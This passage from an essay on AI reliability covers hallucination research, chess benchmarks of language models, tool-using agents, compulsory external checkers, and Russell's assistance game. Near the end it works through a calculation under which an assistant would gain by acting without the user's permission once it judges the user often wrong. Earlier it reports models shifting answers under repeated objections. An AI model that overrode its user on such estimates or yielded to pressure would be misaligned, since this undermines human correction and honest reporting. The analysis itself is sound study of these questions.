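None of these is an argument that language models can't be made reliable. Schaeffer comes closest on his university home page, where he asks readers to think of all their concerns about large language models and then offers Kind as the remedy. Dan Klein, co-founder of the AI company Scaled Cognition, makes the stronger claim in an interview with Bronsdon (2026), *Why LLMs Are Plausibility Engines, Not Truth Engines*. Such claims rest on the idea that a model learns which text is likely, and likely text need not be true. Both men sell products they present as more trustworthy, which is a reason to look at the evidence separately from the advertising.

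Kind answers questions about the user's own files. According to Williams (2026), in *Synsira unveils Kind, a private desktop AI search tool*, it points to the place in the files that supports each answer and replies "I don't know" when they don't contain one. It grew out of a program that Schaeffer wrote to answer his students' questions from course material. Onlea's *Introducing KIND* advertised a version from autumn 2025 that invited users to "chat with your documents". Schaeffer has since told BetaKit that Kind products don't offer chat because he considers it a safety risk.

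Kind's standard paid version costs $18.88 a month and sends portions of the user's data to the cloud. *Synsira Launches Kind Local* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Kind Local Pro, released in July 2026, does all its processing on the user's computer and costs $79 a year. BetaKit says that Kind Local Pro uses open-source AI models but doesn't name them. The models take up six gigabytes, according to *Synsira launches local AI tool for private file searches* (Tarre, 2026). With a common form of compression, six gigabytes can hold about 12 billion numerical settings in total, so the models are small by current standards. A program that answers free-form questions about documents almost certainly contains a language model, so Kind is better described as a restricted use of language models than as a replacement for them.

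Schaeffer calls Kind's answers "hallucination-free" on his home page. Restricting a model to the user's files removes one source of error, because the model no longer has to rely on information from its training. But such programs usually search for relevant passages and then have a model write an answer from them, and both steps can fail. Suppose a tenant's folder contains an old lease with a rent of $900 and a renewal at $1,050. If the search finds only the old lease, the program will report $900 and correctly cite that lease. If it finds both, the model may still use the wrong one. The reference helps a user catch the error if they open the file and know that the lease was renewed.

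Nobody appears to have published a test of Kind's claim. A useful test would have to count declined questions as well as false answers, since a program that always replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Similar claims have failed tests. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested legal research tools that drew their answers from databases of real cases and laws, and found that each hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions. Those tools are now old, and Kind may do better or worse.

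### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, give a different explanation of hallucination in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (September 2025). They attribute it to two causes, neither of which is specific to the design of today's networks.

The first is a shortage of evidence. A model can learn spelling from patterns, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday that way. If a birthday appears only once in the training text, the model has little basis for preferring the right date to the others. Kalai and colleagues prove that the error rate on facts without a pattern should be at least about as high as the share of those facts that appear exactly once. If one birthday in five appears only once, a model that has just learned to imitate its training text should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The proof is about learning from limited data,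 so a different kind of network trained for the same purpose would face the same limit.

The second cause is the way people score models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of getting a date right gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing, so developers who aim for high scores end up with models that guess.

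When OpenAI published the paper, it compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be difficult.

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Declined to answer | 1% | 52% |
| Score if a wrong answer costs nothing | 24 | 22 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs one point | −51 | −4 |

Under the usual scoring, o4-mini looks slightly better, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues suggest telling the model in advance how confident it should be before it answers. If the required confidence is *t*, a wrong answer costs

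t / (1 − t)

points. With *t* at 90% the cost is nine points. A model that is 80% sure would then lose a point on average by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1), while one that is 95% sure would gain half a point.

This is good evidence against the claim that language models must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues note that a program would never hallucinate if it had a fixed list of answers and a calculator, and answered "I don't know" to everything else. It would resemble an endgame database, which is always right about the positions it covers and contains nothing about the rest. People want a general assistant to answer questions that nobody has listed, which requires it to estimate its own uncertainty. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined to answer more than half the questions and was still wrong on 54% of those it answered.

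Those figures are from 2025 and come from unusually hard questions, so they don't describe current models in everyday use. They show that a hallucination rate means little without knowing how hard the questions were and what share the model declined to answer. Declining to answer also doesn't help with errors the model doesn't detect, such as misreading a lease.

### General models at the chessboard

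Chess can show whether a language model's errors come from a lack of knowledge or from something else. The rules are short and exact, and any large model's training data must contain them many times, along with a huge number of games. So if a model makes an illegal move, the reason can't be that the rule appeared only once in that data.

General models that choose their own moves still play chess badly. *LLMs vs Chess* (Ozsvald, January 2026) reported that GPT 5.2, Opus 4.5 and two Chinese models each lost all six games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, at its lowest setting. *ChessArena* (Liu, 2026) tested 13 models in more than 800 games. None beat a program that plays like a human amateur, and some lost to a player that chose moves at random. A small model with extra training on chess came close to much larger reasoning models, so at least part of the weakness comes from what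 developers train general models to do. *LLM Chess* (2025) ranked more than 50 models using an opponent that moved at random, although that is a low standard.

jonathan (2026), a blogger at York University in Toronto (not Schaeffer), argues in *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* that language models play chess poorly because they don't keep track of the board. He relies on the website ChessBench, which rated the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 1149. If that rating is comparable with human ones, the model would score about one point in 2,400 games against a grandmaster rated 2500. Gemini also forfeited up to 8.5% of its games by making an illegal move, and weaker models forfeited up to about a third.

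His main evidence is an experiment with Claude Opus. Only 8% of its moves were legal when it had to work out the options itself, but 73% were legal when it received a list of legal moves. This fits his explanation, since the list removes the need to derive legal moves from the board. But more than a quarter of the moves were still illegal when Claude only had to pick from the list, which suggests that tracking the board is not the whole problem. His explanation also rests on an architecture that the models share, so it has difficulty accounting for the large differences between them.

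Claude wrote the blog's summary of the ChessBench results. It first disputed jonathan's argument and then agreed after repeated objections, so its agreement adds little support for the argument. In another exchange, jonathan asked ChatGPT several times whether a simple argument was sound. Its answer changed from a qualified yes to no and back to yes, although he had given it no new relevant information.

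None of these tests includes the models released in autumn 2026. Even if newer models play much better, a higher rating would not show that they never make illegal moves.

### When a model writes its own chess program

Language models are much better at chess when they can write software. In *Agent Plasticity*, Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) let models build their own tools for board games and improve those tools through experience. The models' networks stayed fixed. Each game began without memory of earlier conversations, but the model could use programs, strategies and notes saved from previous rounds.

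In the main chess experiment, a model played 16 training games against a restricted version of Stockfish. It then received the moves, the results and feedback on the quality of its play, and revised its tools. The model went through this cycle 20 times. At each stage the team also ran 12 games against opponents of similar strength, but never showed the model the results. A win counted as one point and a draw as half.

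Claude Fable 5 scored 37.5% in these separate games at the start and an average of 73.3% over the last five stages. Claude Opus 5 rose from 25.0% to 66.4%, and GPT-5.6 Sol from almost nothing to 36.9%. Each starting score is uncertain because it comes from only 12 games, but the gains are too large to be luck. The models could already run code in their first games, so the starting scores don't measure how well they play unaided. Part of the improvement may come from the extra computation used to revise the tools rather than from the lessons of the games.

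In one run, Fable 5 wrote a chess engine, a program that looks ahead to choose moves, without outside libraries. It then fixed the engine after specific defeats. When an attack on the engine's king succeeded, Fable 5 added a search for moves that escape check. When the engine squandered winning positions, Fable 5 changed how it handled repeated positions, a problem the checkers team also had to solve. After the engine failed to win an endgame while ahead, Fable 5 gave it more time in endgames. In a later game, the engine held a drawn position until Stockfish made a mistake, and then won.

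The method also worked in other games, but unevenly. On a 5 × 5 Go board, Fable 5's score rose from 20% to 80%, though it reached only 50% against stronger opponents. Opus 5 also improved a great deal at Go, but at the last stage it made an error while revising its tools, and its score dropped sharply.

Some models rarely used the tools and notes they had saved. Singh and colleagues found that, when a saved tool or note was relevant to a chess move, GPT-5.6 Luna used none about 98% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 87%. The share was only 2% to 6% for Fable 5, Opus 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In the main experiment, GPT-5.5 used its tools for at least 96% of relevant moves for several stages, then for no more than half, although the tools had not changed. In one of its runs, its notes contained repeated instructions to load its move-picking program at once, but it still began by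 listing and reading files.

Using the tools didn't guarantee good play either. Opus 4.8 used them nearly all the time but improved only modestly at chess, and its Go score fell from 40% to between 10% and 25%. Among the four models that relied on their tools most, 83% to 99% of the remaining mistakes happened while a relevant tool was in use. These counts depend partly on the judgement of another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, so they are less certain than the game results.

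### Symbolic code or general learning?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that language models need help from symbolic AI, meaning programs that follow explicit rules. In an interview with the World Science Festival, he said that most recent progress had come from the "harness", the software around the models, rather than from making the models larger. "That harness is really symbolic AI," he said, giving loops, conditions and Python interpreters as examples. In his view, developers use them because language models are not reliable on their own.

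The chess experiment partly supports him. The networks didn't change, so all of the improvement came from saved code and notes and how the models used them. But the models wrote that code themselves, and given the same opportunity, one built a strong chess engine while several others barely improved. The improvement therefore depended heavily on the quality of the model as well as on the harness.

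Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning from trial and error, drew a different lesson from games in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that researchers repeatedly build human knowledge into their programs, which helps at first, but that two general methods, search and learning, eventually do better by using more computation. Noam Brown makes a similar argument for giving language models more time to think. Checkers only partly fits Sutton's argument, because Chinook searched enormous numbers of positions but also used features that its team had refined with a human expert.

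Sutton doesn't think language models fully apply this lesson. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025, he objected that they learn to imitate what people have written rather than learning from the consequences of their own actions. He expects systems that learn continually from experience to replace them. The models in the chess experiment did learn from the results of their games, but only by changing their notes and tools, which is less than Sutton wants.

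His lesson is about which methods become most capable, not which can be trusted. KataGo learned through search and self-play, much as he recommends, and became far stronger than any human, but an amateur who knew the ring attack could still beat it.

### Optional tools and compulsory checks

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, would have separate programs, rather than the language model, guarantee that a plan is correct. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), he and his colleagues have a model propose a plan and these programs test it. If a test fails, the model receives the reason and tries again. On block-stacking puzzles, GPT-4 found a correct plan in 82% of cases within 15 rounds. When the team disguised the names of the objects and actions, GPT-4 succeeded in only about 10%.

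Later in 2024, Kambhampati's group found that a newer model, OpenAI's o1-preview, solved 97.8% of the ordinary block puzzles without an outside checker. This weakens the claim that language models can't plan, but not the argument for checking, because about one in 45 plans will still be wrong and a user needs the checker to know which ones.

The checker provides this assurance only if the model can't bypass it. Suppose a model makes an illegal chess move 5% of the time when it chooses for itself, but has a tool that always returns a legal move. Over 40 moves, its chance of making no illegal moves depends heavily on how often it uses the tool.

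| How the model chooses its moves | Chance of 40 legal moves |
|---|---|
| Never uses the tool | 13% |
| Uses it for half the moves | 36% |
| Uses it for 95% of the moves | 90% |
| Can submit only moves that the tool has accepted | 100% |

In the first three rows, the system's reliability still depends on the model's behavior, which can change from one stage to the next, as GPT-5.5's did. In the last row, every move would be legal even if the model were as unreliable as GPT-5.6 Luna. Lean has this role in mathematics, because its kernel rejects bad proofs no matter how an agent argues for them.

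A system can therefore be reliable in an exact sense even when it contains an unreliable language model. This is a serious objection to the claim that language models are the wrong basis for reliable AI, but only if a program can test the property that matters. A legal move may still lose the game, and a checker that tests only legality will let it through. A program could require every answer from Kind to quote a passage that appears in the user's files, as a program did for the debaters in Khan and colleagues' experiment. That would rule out invented quotations, but an answer could still quote an outdated lease.

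### Systems that are unsure what people want

Compulsory checks enforce whatever somebody has written down, and Stuart Russell worries that people write down the wrong thing. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he proposes that a machine should be uncertain about what people want and learn it from their behaviour. He also co-wrote the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal, which relies on explicit specifications.

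Russell and his colleagues have analysed this as a game between a person and a machine. Suppose an assistant thinks a booking has a 70% chance of being worth +10 to the user and a 30% chance of being worth −10. Booking without asking is worth 4 on average. If the user knows which case applies and can veto the booking, asking is worth 7 on average, because the bad booking never happens. The assistant's uncertainty gives it a reason to accept correction, since it would gain nothing by asking if it were certain of the user's wishes.

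The result depends on how good the user's judgement is. If the user decides wrongly with probability *m*, asking is worth

7(1 − m) − 3m = 7 − 10m,

which falls below 4 once the user is wrong more than 30% of the time. The assistant would then do better, by its own calculation, to go ahead without permission. That calculation also depends on its estimates of what the user wants and how often the user errs, and nobody can look these up as they can look up the rules of checkers.

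Russell's proposal addresses a machine's goals, so it would not by itself stop false statements. An assistant could defer to its user perfectly and still quote the wrong rent. The proposal also doesn't require giving up language models. A developer could in principle train one to behave as Russell proposes, but training alone would not prove that it always does.
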